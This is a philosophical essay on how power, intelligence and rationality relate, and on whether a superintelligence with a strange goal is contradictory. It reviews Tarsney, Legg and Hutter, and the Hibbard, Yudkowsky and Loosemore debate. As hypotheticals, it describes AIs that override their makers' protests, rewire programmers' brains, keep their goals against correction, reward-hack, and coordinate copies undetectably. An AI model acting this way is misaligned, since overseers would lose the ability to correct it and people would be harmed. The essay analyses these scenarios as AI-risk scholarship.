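# Power, intelligence and rationality: must a powerful agent be rational, and can it be irrational?

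## What power, intelligence and rationality mean, and how they get confused

Power, intelligence and rationality are properties of agents, meaning anything that acts to bring things about, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An agent's power is the range of outcomes it can bring about from its current position, including those it can achieve only because of its money, office or allies. Its intelligence is its skill at achieving goals across many different situations. An agent is rational, in the narrow sense that economists and decision theorists usually intend, when it chooses means that serve its own goals, given what it believes. Philosophers, economists and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) all make claims about how the three relate. Some argue that a very powerful agent would have to be rational, and others that it could be both powerful and foolish.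 Part of the disagreement comes from using one of the three words where another belongs.

### Patel's puzzle

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) gives a good example of the confusion. Someone asked the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel what intelligence is, and he gave the common answer that it is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that his answer had defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

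Intelligence can be defined more narrowly as skill with abstract concepts, such as people use to rotate shapes in their heads. Under this definition, intelligence and power are different, because the people with the most of this skill, such as physicists, are plainly not the most powerful. Patel guesses that extreme power correlates even more weakly with abstract reasoning than with height, but gives no figures, and only measurements of powerful people's abilities could check the guess. Even if it is right, intelligence might help people a great deal as they rise to power. We would expect a weak correlation at the very top if ambition, charm and luck also matter.

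Patel's own account of power rests on cooperation. Games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us, on this view, because their designers built them to isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump can do a great deal because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. Patel makes the same point about whole societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, yet a Britain with many Trevithicks in it built a global empire. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel adds that a person's IQ predicts income only modestly while a nation's average IQ goes closely with how the nation fares, since clever societies cooperate and save more. (The national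 correlation alone leaves open how much of the effect runs backwards, from wealth to schooling to test scores.)

A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, accepted much of this but drew a more worrying conclusion about AI. The reader argued that people have to pool their abilities to pursue large goals. One person understands the physics, another can lead a crowd, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. AI systems need not split abilities up this way. A company could run thousands of copies of one model, nearly identical except for their context, and the right training might give that model both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. These copies could cooperate toward their goals in ways that humans would find hard to prevent or even detect.

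Patel and the reader both trace power to cooperation, but they disagree about what cooperation requires. Patel thinks it requires trust and authority, which other people have to grant. The reader thinks sameness is enough, and copying provides that automatically. The reader's argument works only if the copies share goals. As the reader acknowledges, somebody also has to build the copies and give them an opening to act on the world. Until then, they would have a great deal of intelligence but very little power, which is the distinction Patel draws.

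The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had drawn much the same distinction a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split "intelligence" into capability and power, and use the split to argue against the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. In an interview featured in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said more simply that power belongs to an AI system and its environment together, and that people control the environment. That is a sound definition of power, but whether people control the environment is a factual matter. They could lose that control, because a skilled enough agent may change its own environment by earning money or winning allies. Only evidence can show how often skill leads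 to a position of power.

### Power as a set of options

The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the definition exact in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree. At some forks the agent chooses, at others chance decides with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every fork where it has a choice. Following a strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's power is the set of all lotteries it could obtain through its choice of strategy, and a wider set means more power.

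"Wider" can mean several things, which an example can help separate. Suppose a traveller can end up in the town, on the coast or in the mountains. Anna can travel only by bus, and her ticket is to the town. Ben has a car and can drive to any of the three places, or roll dice to choose among them with whatever odds he likes. Ben can bring about everything Anna can, and more, so he has more power. Tarsney calls this relation inclusion. It does not guarantee that everyone would prefer Ben's position, since someone who only wants to be in the town does equally well with the ticket. Tarsney proves that an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose the larger set of options than the smaller one, though it is not certain to.

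Carla sits in a taxi whose driver picks one of the three places at random, with equal odds. Ben can match those odds or shift them a little in any direction, including toward the place he likes best, so anyone who cares at all where they end up would do better in his position than in Carla's. Tarsney calls this stronger relation interiority, because the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger one. The proof gives certainty, or at least probability 1, when interiority holds. Money and energy may come close to giving this kind of power, since they help with nearly anything.

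A third, looser definition of power counts options without regard to which options they are. Dan has tickets to the coast and the mountains but cannot reach the town, so his set of options does not contain Anna's. It would if we swapped the labels "town" and "coast" in his set, so Dan has more power than Anna on this definition. Here Tarsney can prove only the weaker result that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

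None of these relations ranks every pair of positions, because real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank all possible positions if power, so defined, would attract agents regardless of their goals. There may be no answer to whether a newspaper owner has more power than a general. Calling an agent "very powerful" is safe when the comparison is lopsided, as between a head of state and a private citizen, but much less safe otherwise.

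Power, on this definition, is about what an agent could do, whether or not it would do it. A foolish driver of Ben's car can reach the same three destinations as a wise one, so an agent can have many options and choose badly among them. But power can still depend on intelligence. A burglar who does not know a safe's combination can turn the dial but cannot reliably open the door, and Tarsney treats information and improvements in thinking as ways of enlarging the set of lotteries.

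The other feature is that the definition does not depend on the agent's own goals. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Gallow's warning that if power just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively, then it is true but uninteresting that power is useful to have. Claims about rationality can have the same problem. If "powerful" means "good at getting what it wants", then a powerful and irrational agent is close to a contradiction, but only because of how the word was defined, so we learn nothing about agents from it.

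### Intelligence apart from starting position

The definition that got Patel into trouble is nearly the same as a respectable one in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter gathered ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by individual psychologists, and looked for what they shared. One, by Robert Sternberg, describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your own social and cultural setting. From these they drew a working definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It differs visibly from Patel's only when Legg and Hutter express it mathematically.

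In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Their first example is a game in which the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each right answer. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. An agent that can only follow this policy will do badly if the coins nearly always land heads, while one that keeps count and adjusts its guesses will do well with either pair. Environments in this sense include games, puzzles, jobs and anything else that can respond to actions with better or worse results.

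The measure of intelligence adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is the rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action. An environment, μ, is the rule that produces the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which Legg and Hutter measure by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. They call the result, Υ (capital upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

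Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter use the factor 2^(−K(μ)) to give simpler ones more weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits and another has 10, which is unrealistically short but makes the arithmetic easy. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one gets about 0.113 from the pair. An agent with those expected rewards reversed gets about 0.013. An agent must therefore handle most simple environments to score well, and excelling in one complex environment adds almost nothing. For this reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, a very low score, below that of a crude learning program that only remembers which actions have brought rewards. Breadth is still a concern with much stronger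 systems. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but still calls GPT-6 narrow, because it can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but cannot do a video editor's job.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Given the series 2, 4, 6, 8, we predict 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could change which of two agents scores higher. No computer can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the exact score of any person or machine, and Legg and Hutter say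 they do not know how well a human would do.

For the Stalin puzzle, these difficulties matter less than the fact that the formula uses the same set E and the same weights for every agent, and only π changes. An office, a fortune or an army belongs to the environment, so an agent gets no credit for starting with one. To compare Stalin with a Moscow clerk, we would have to know how each would do in the dictator's place, in the clerk's, and in a vast number of other situations, but we can observe each of them only in the life he actually lived.

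Suppose X starts with 100 units of some resource and turns them into 110, while Y starts with 10 and turns them into 20. X ends with more than five times as much as Y, so anyone who judges by results will call X more capable. But X has increased its stake by only a tenth, while Y has doubled its own. If they traded places and grew their resources at the same rates, X would turn 10 units into 11 and Y would turn 100 into 200. Over the two positions together, X would collect 121 units and Y would collect 220. Y is therefore more skilled, and X finished ahead at first only because it started with more power. (Legg and Hutter would scale the amounts down to keep the totals below 1, which leaves the ratio unchanged.)

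The conclusion depends on the supposition about rates, though. Perhaps each of them can add 10 units to any stake and no more. In that case X would have turned 10 into 20 and Y 100 into 110, and they are equally skilled. The original results, 110 and 20, are consistent with both suppositions. So we can learn little about powerful agents' intelligence from their success unless we also know how they, or others like them, perform from different starting points.

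Luck is another reason not to judge skill by results. V is an expected reward, an average over everything that might have happened, so the actual outcome can differ from it. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. An intelligent player tries both answers and has settled on yes by the thirteenth note, but the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern may say no and live. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, because the player could not have known about the shooting.

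None of this means Stalin was stupid. He did not inherit the office, and he must have risen to it partly through skill at reading and outmanoeuvring rivals. Legg and Hutter's measure covers performance across all environments, so that skill raises the score only in the environments where it helps.

### Rationality, goals and coherence

We can measure an agent's intelligence without considering what it wants. In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment sets the goal by giving rewards, and the agent's score depends on how much reward it collects. Instrumental rationality, by contrast, depends on the agent's own goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else, as most people want money. An agent is instrumentally rational if it picks the means that, given its beliefs, best serve its final goals. Suppose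 a woman wants above all to reach a wedding on time. If she believes the motorway is open, it is rational for her to take it, even if the police closed it an hour ago. Taking it would be irrational if she believed that it was closed and that a side road was clear. The player who said yes to the thirteenth note made no error of this kind.

Some philosophers hold that certain final goals are irrational in themselves, however well a person pursues them. A man whose only final goal is to own as many bottle caps as possible, and who gives up friends, health and sleep for it with perfect planning, is instrumentally rational. On this view he is still irrational, because nobody has good reason to care about bottle caps that much. When people call a ruler irrational, they may mean that he pursues his aims badly or that the aims themselves are irrational, and the two claims need different evidence.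 A ruler who conquers three neighbours for the sake of a prophecy may be irrational only in the second sense.

Decision theorists describe instrumental rationality with preferences and utilities. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a farmer can plant a hardy crop that is certain to yield an outcome worth 60 to her, or a delicate one with an even chance of 100 or 10. The delicate crop has an expected utility of 55 (half of 100 plus half of 10), so if she maximises expected utility, she plants the hardy one. As Tarsney notes, expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so the bottle-cap collector can maximise expected utility too.

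Coherence is consistency among an agent's preferences and beliefs. Suppose the farmer prefers wheat to barley, barley to oats, and oats to wheat. No set of utilities can represent these preferences, because the number for wheat would have to be greater than itself. Decision theorists state coherence conditions as axioms and prove what follows for agents that meet or break them. Coherence depends only on whether the preferences fit together, not on what they are about. It is also only part of rationality, since an agent with consistent preferences may still forget to act on them. An agent with circular preferences may never meet anyone who notices or takes advantage of them.

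AI researchers commonly assume that a capable agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney also assumes this, but calls the assumption substantive and doubts the usual argument for it, that training or self-correction will weed out any agent that exposes itself to sure losses. If this doubt is justified, proofs about expected utility maximisers apply to one possible kind of powerful agent, and it remains open whether real agents are of that kind.

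Intelligence and instrumental rationality overlap by definition, which can mislead even careful writers. Legg and Hutter describe a theoretical agent, AIXI, that has the highest possible score on their measure of intelligence. At every step it takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, which makes it an expected utility maximiser whose utility is reward. Perfect intelligence on this measure therefore includes perfect instrumental rationality. But AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. Every actual agent falls short of it, and one could do well in most environments while acting against its own goals in a few. Power has no such link to rationality, even at its maximum, because an agent could have every lottery over outcomes available to it and choose one at random.

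### Four cases and three claims

A person can have power, rationality, both or neither. The owner of a large shipping line who wants steady profits, and so insures the fleet and turns down a reckless merger, has both. A tenant with little money who works out which bill can wait a week, and always keeps back the bus fare to work, is just as rational but has hardly any power. An heir who wants above all to pass on a great fortune intact, but gambles part of it at a casino every weekend, has power without rationality. A low-paid clerk who wants only to retire early, but spends every spare pound on lottery tickets while knowing the odds, has neither. These judgments depend on what each person wants. If the heir's final goal were the thrill of gambling, going to the casino might be perfectly rational.

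These cases show that the combinations are possible in ordinary life, but not how common each is, or whether agents like the heir survive when the stakes and the competition are much greater. People make three different claims about that, and often defend one with arguments for another.

One claim is that a powerful agent can be rational whatever its goals. This would be false if some goals could not be combined with great power and good reasoning, or if having a mad enough goal were itself irrational, as philosophers with stricter standards of rationality hold. The claim is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply anything about how powerful agents usually behave.

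Another claim is that power tends to bring rationality. Individual exceptions don't refute a tendency, so evidence for it has to come from many agents or from a mechanism. Powerful agents may be able to buy advice and time to think. Rational agents may gain power faster, which would produce the same correlation, but with rationality as the cause. Or competition may remove agents who do badly and leave the rational ones in charge. But power also protects agents from the consequences of their mistakes, which works against all three mechanisms. Suppose a foolish agent starts with 100 units and loses 5 per cent a year, while a sensible one starts with 10 and gains 5 per cent a year. The sensible agent needs about 23 years to catch up.

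The last and strongest claim is that power requires rationality, so no agent can be both very powerful and irrational. A single real example would refute it, and the heir at the casino already refutes the unqualified version. Its defenders can reply that it applies only to much more power than any heir has, to power that lasts, or to the worst kinds of irrationality. Each of these limits makes the claim easier to believe but means that it rules out less.

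## Whether a superintelligence with a strange goal is a contradiction

Writers on AI risk use "superintelligence" to mean an imagined system that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. In one of their best-known examples, a superintelligence takes control of the galaxy and fills it with microscopic smiley faces. Critics reply that this description contradicts itself, because a machine intelligent enough to take over a galaxy would not do something so stupid with it. If they are right, a powerful machine that reasons well cannot have certain goals, and we can rule out some frightening machines without testing anything.

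### Smiley faces

The example began as an objection to a plan for making AI safe. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what those machines learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, asked what would happen if the recogniser also accepted a tiny drawing of a smile. A powerful machine whose values came from that recogniser could produce far more "happiness" by making molecular smiley faces than by pleasing people.

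Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this story relies on contradictory assumptions. The AI must be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Even simple neural networks, programs that learn from examples, can learn the difference.

The objection depends on the unstated premise that a machine able to tell two things apart will also value them differently. Yudkowsky rejects this premise in *Magical Categories*. A computer can tell that two photographs differ by comparing their pixels. Deciding whether both count as smiles is harder, because a picture is a positive example only relative to some concept, and many concepts fit any set of labelled examples.

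A learner has to favour some concepts before it sees any examples, because many concepts will fit whatever examples it is given, and it may not favour the one we intend. If only four pictures were possible, there would be 16 concepts, since a concept answers yes or no for each picture. If a teacher labelled two of the pictures, four concepts would still fit, and for each unlabelled picture two of them would answer yes and two no. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, which allows 2^65,536 pictures and 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each label halves the number of concepts that still fit, so even a million labels leave an enormous number. Yudkowsky tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that was meant to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It sorted the researchers' 100 test photographs perfectly but failed the Pentagon's own tests. It had learned to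 tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

All this shows that a recogniser could go wrong, which is weaker than showing that it would. Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, and predicted that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build an excellent recogniser. Perhaps so, but that is a forecast about engineering. If the engineers failed, their machine would contain no contradiction, since it could distinguish a smiley face from a person perfectly well and still count both as smiles. A perfect recogniser would not save the plan either. As Yudkowsky points out, a machine that valued only real human smiles could wire people's faces into permanent ones. (Hibbard revised the plan in 2004, so that people's expressions of agreement would help define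 happiness, and later abandoned it.)

### Loosemore's charge of contradiction

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, moved the charge from perception to reasoning. The Maverick Nanny is a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness. It concludes that the best method is to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, and it does so over their protests. If a person proposed something like this, Loosemore observes, most of us would question that person's sanity, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent for reaching the same conclusion. His argument goes roughly as follows:

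1. A superintelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. When its makers protest that a plan conflicts with what they intended, it has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong in this case.
3. The Nanny carries out the plan anyway, as if its conclusion were certain.
4. To know that a conclusion is doubtful, and yet act as if it were certain, is a contradiction.
5. No superintelligence could tolerate so gross a contradiction, so the Nanny could not exist.

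Loosemore uses the term "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" for the Nanny's refusal to reconsider. A machine that follows the doctrine may still reach uncertain conclusions, for instance that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of success. But once its reasoning engine produces that figure, the machine never considers that the engine may have made a mistake, whatever evidence turns up.

A superintelligence would have many reasons for doubt. Some of its abstract concepts may not correspond clearly to anything in the world. New information can overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities may contain errors. Updates to its reasoning engine may change its conclusions in unexpected ways. Because its resources are limited, it has to cut its searches short, and a slightly longer search might have given a different answer.

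Loosemore blames the doctrine on one kind of design, which he calls "canonical logical AI". Such a machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements, derives new statements by rules, and chooses whatever maximises expected utility. He contrasts it with "swarm relaxation intelligence", in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. No single statement of a goal controls what a swarm does. Loosemore counted the human population, about seven billion, as working swarms, and found no logical AI with general abilities. He predicts that even the worst-designed superintelligence would make itself safe, because a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm, storing the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions as securely as possible.

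### Knowing what the makers meant

Yudkowsky's defenders deny that the Nanny reasons in this way. In the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one participant agrees that the doctrine is crazy but says that Yudkowsky does not believe it. On this view, the Nanny listens to the protests, updates its beliefs, and understands that its makers now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. It goes ahead because it wants to make people happy, as its program defines "happy", and its makers' regret doesn't change that. The usual slogan is that the genie can know what you meant and still not care. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the slogan, even though it argues against treating intelligence as a neutral engine that can serve any goal.

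People can be in the same position. A tax adviser may know exactly what legislators meant a tax relief to do and still use a loophole in it to save a client money. We might disapprove, but the adviser has not misunderstood the law or reasoned badly, because the adviser was not trying to carry out the legislators' intentions. If the Nanny is like the adviser, the critics have mistaken a goal they do not share for an error of reasoning.

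A machine could be highly intelligent and still not correct its goal. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky suggests this seems strange because people picture an AI as a "ghost-in-the-machine", which receives its code as a set of instructions and can reinterpret them kindly. No such ghost exists, so any wish to correct the code would have to come from the code itself or from the machine's training. Engineers also have to set the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand what they mean. By the time it does understand, it already has a goal, and it will judge any proposed correction by that goal.

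Engineers could add code that checks the machine's plans with them. Yudkowsky calls this an extremely good idea but warns that they could get the checking code wrong too. A machine that maximises its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. He has a point if the machine must consult them before every action, because the rewiring would break that rule. But a machine that simply maximises their satisfaction has no such rule.

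Loosemore defended himself in the online discussion. He wrote that the doctrine is only a short name for what his opponents describe, a machine that sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite overwhelming evidence that its plan is inconsistent with that goal. He conceded that certain planning mechanisms would produce the Nanny's behaviour. But he expected those mechanisms to make a machine behave incoherently all the time, so that it would never learn enough about the world to outwit humanity.

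Loosemore also answers the charge that he commits the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which protects a claim by redefining a word. Someone commits it by claiming that no Scotsman puts sugar on porridge and then, on meeting one who does, saying that he is no true Scotsman. Loosemore might seem to do the same when he says that no true superintelligence would use the drip. He replies with the example of a sea slug. If someone says that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, we can object that no true sea slug did it, and this is not a fallacy, because a sea slug is small and its soft mouth could not get through bone. He thinks that a machine so bad at handling context that it can tolerate a glaring contradiction would be just as badly equipped to outwit anyone.

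That is a fair defence against the charge of fallacy, because Loosemore gives a reason for excluding the Nanny and does not just redefine the word. But his reason is that the Nanny contradicts itself, and his opponents deny that it does.

### Three machines

Whether the Nanny contradicts itself depends on what its goal is, and both sides often leave that vague. We can compare three versions with different designs, all equally good at prediction and planning. Each one plans to put everyone on the drip and hears its makers protest.

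The detector machine's goal is the highest possible total output from a smile detector. It learns from the protest that its makers dislike the plan, which it probably knew already, and it may infer that they will try to switch it off. But the protest is no evidence that the drip will produce fewer smiles. The machine can doubt its own reasoning as much as Loosemore thinks it should, recheck its chemistry, and still go ahead. Given its goal, it has made no mistake, although its makers did when they chose the detector.

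The listener wants its makers to get what they want, but it can't observe their wishes, so it relies on an estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they want the drip. It values the drip at 10 if they want it and −50 if they don't, and it values doing nothing at 0. The drip then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it looks worthwhile. Then the makers protest. The listener estimates that they would protest 5 per cent of the time if they wanted the drip, perhaps through a misunderstanding, and 95 per cent of the time if they didn't. The probability that they want the drip falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent. The drip's expected utility falls to about −31, so the listener drops the plan.

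It would have done even better to ask before forming any intention to act. If it asks first and uses the drip only when nobody protests, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 = 8.3, about twice what it could expect from acting at once. Rewiring its makers' brains would be pointless, because it could then learn nothing from their answers about what they want now. If its goal were to satisfy whatever they will want later, rewiring them might work very well. *Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry* makes the general point that some goals refer to things whose nature an agent has to discover. An agent may have any such goal, but it cannot rationally believe whatever it likes about what the goal refers to.

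The stubborn machine has the listener's goal and the same numbers, but it ignores the protest. It might do so by leaving its estimate at 90 per cent, although by its own reckoning the protest is strong evidence. Or it might lower the estimate to 32 per cent, calculate that the drip is worth −31, and use the drip anyway. A participant in the discussion with Loosemore noticed that his descriptions of the doctrine fit both faults. In one passage the machine does something foolish because it thinks it is correct, and in another it sees the folly but cannot stop itself. Loosemore saw no substantial difference, and said he had meant a machine that sees the folly. In either case the stubborn machine is irrational by its own lights, because it fails to serve a goal that it really has. (Ignoring makers who protest at everything would be no fault, since their protests would carry no information.)

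Loosemore's argument therefore works against the stubborn machine but not the detector machine. It shows that a fully rational machine cannot aim to do what its makers want while disregarding good evidence of what that is. This is a problem for anyone who imagines an AI with kind intentions that tramples on everybody's wishes. But Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine never had kind intentions, so the argument is no reason to call it incoherent.

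Loosemore's prediction that the machine would redesign itself also depends on the goal. The stubborn machine would achieve more of what it wants if it listened, so it has a reason to rebuild itself, provided it can act on the faults it notices in itself. The detector machine has a reason to stay as it is, because a version that deferred to its makers would produce fewer smiles.

Even the stubborn machine may be possible, since an agent can be irrational about one subject and brilliant at others. Loosemore expects that this fault would also damage the rest of its thinking. That prediction, like the better-known one that agents will look more coherent as they become more capable, is about how minds develop, and only evidence from actual systems can support it.

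Loosemore was right to doubt that explicit logic would produce the most capable AI. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are closer to swarms. But networks can pursue strange goals too. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, discusses systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect rewards indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as their designers intended. These systems are narrow and have goals only in a loose sense, but like the detector machine, they skilfully pursue a badly chosen target.

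### Whether a goal can be irrational in itself

Philosophers who call the bottle-cap collector irrational would say the same of the detector machine, however well it serves its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to set aside the question of whether such goals are irrational. He proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating digits of pi. The thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

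The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI defend this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair wherever they do that. But calling a superintelligence with a strange goal a contradiction means claiming that it is impossible, and the modest thesis is enough to answer that claim.

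Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because of cases like one that Derek Parfit described in 1984. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational in itself. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

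Not everyone agrees that the man is irrational. In Parfit's version, he does care about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday comes, so he may spend that day trying to undo his earlier plans. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a man who remains indifferent even during the pain. He stays calm, like a monk on hot coals, so perhaps he doesn't really suffer. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), objects that Street has changed the experience as well as the date. To hold the experience fixed, he has the man choose between two kinds of suffering produced by a machine: intense suffering on Tuesday, while he believes it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Someone indifferent to future Tuesdays has to choose the intense suffering, which still seems irrational.

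Even if Chappell is right, we cannot infer that the man will fail to get what he wants, let alone that nobody like him could exist.

Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, can make a more ambitious argument. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, an AI might discover and adopt them, whatever its designers want. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the assumptions behind this hope the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Objective moral truths have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent has to be able to learn them, and knowing them has to compel the agent to act on them. (Even then we might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace us with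 something that enjoys itself more efficiently.)

Internalism is the claim that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower.

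Internalism also fails to rule out a superintelligence with a strange goal. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel the slightest inclination to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor's moral judgements are not sincere, because sincere ones would come with some motivation. Dung argues that a superintelligence could similarly announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would conclude that it had not really made a moral judgement, but it would be just as dangerous.

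A defender of the orthogonality thesis can therefore leave the dispute about internalism open, although Yudkowsky's statement of the thesis, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, includes the claim that internalism is false. Bostrom allows that moral facts might exist and might motivate anyone who fully understood them, but an agent could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom's version is easier to defend because it assumes less.

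*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis. It claims that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is plausible for organisms, but it shows only that an intelligent agent needs some values, which the detector machine has. Engineers can also reward a machine for things that no organism needs.

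### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, grant that goals and intelligence are independent in Bostrom's sense, but doubt that intelligence in that sense is enough to make a machine dangerous to humanity as a whole. They reconstruct the standard case for that danger from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, a machine could escape our control only if it had general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, whereas goals vary freely only with instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody has supplied. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

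Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program could threaten humanity only if it could step back from the board as the general does, and see that its electricity supply or its opponents' psychology affects its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would not also ask whether chess is worth winning. Defenders of the standard case seem to think that a superintelligent Go program could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, since people reflect on their goals, revise them, and act on the revisions.

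Häggström replies that the machine can consider any thought that we can. Considering a thought is different from accepting it, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The thought that something is more important than winning at Go is false if "important" means "useful for winning at Go", and the machine is then right to reject it. If "important" refers to some human morality, the machine may well accept the thought and still have no reason to act on it.

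The machine also has a reason to keep its goal, because its present goal is the standard it would use to judge whether to change it. If a paperclip maximiser expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching to protecting ecosystems, it will keep its goal. Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants the team to win. A change of heart might lead the player to join the opponents, making the original team less likely to win. So the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a basis, since thinking about electricity helps a machine to win at Go and giving up Go does not.

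An agent sometimes has reason to change its own final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's code and gives it an ultimatum. If the maximiser switches its goal to protecting ecosystems, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips forever. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser works out that switching leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. Bostrom gives another example, in which an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it.

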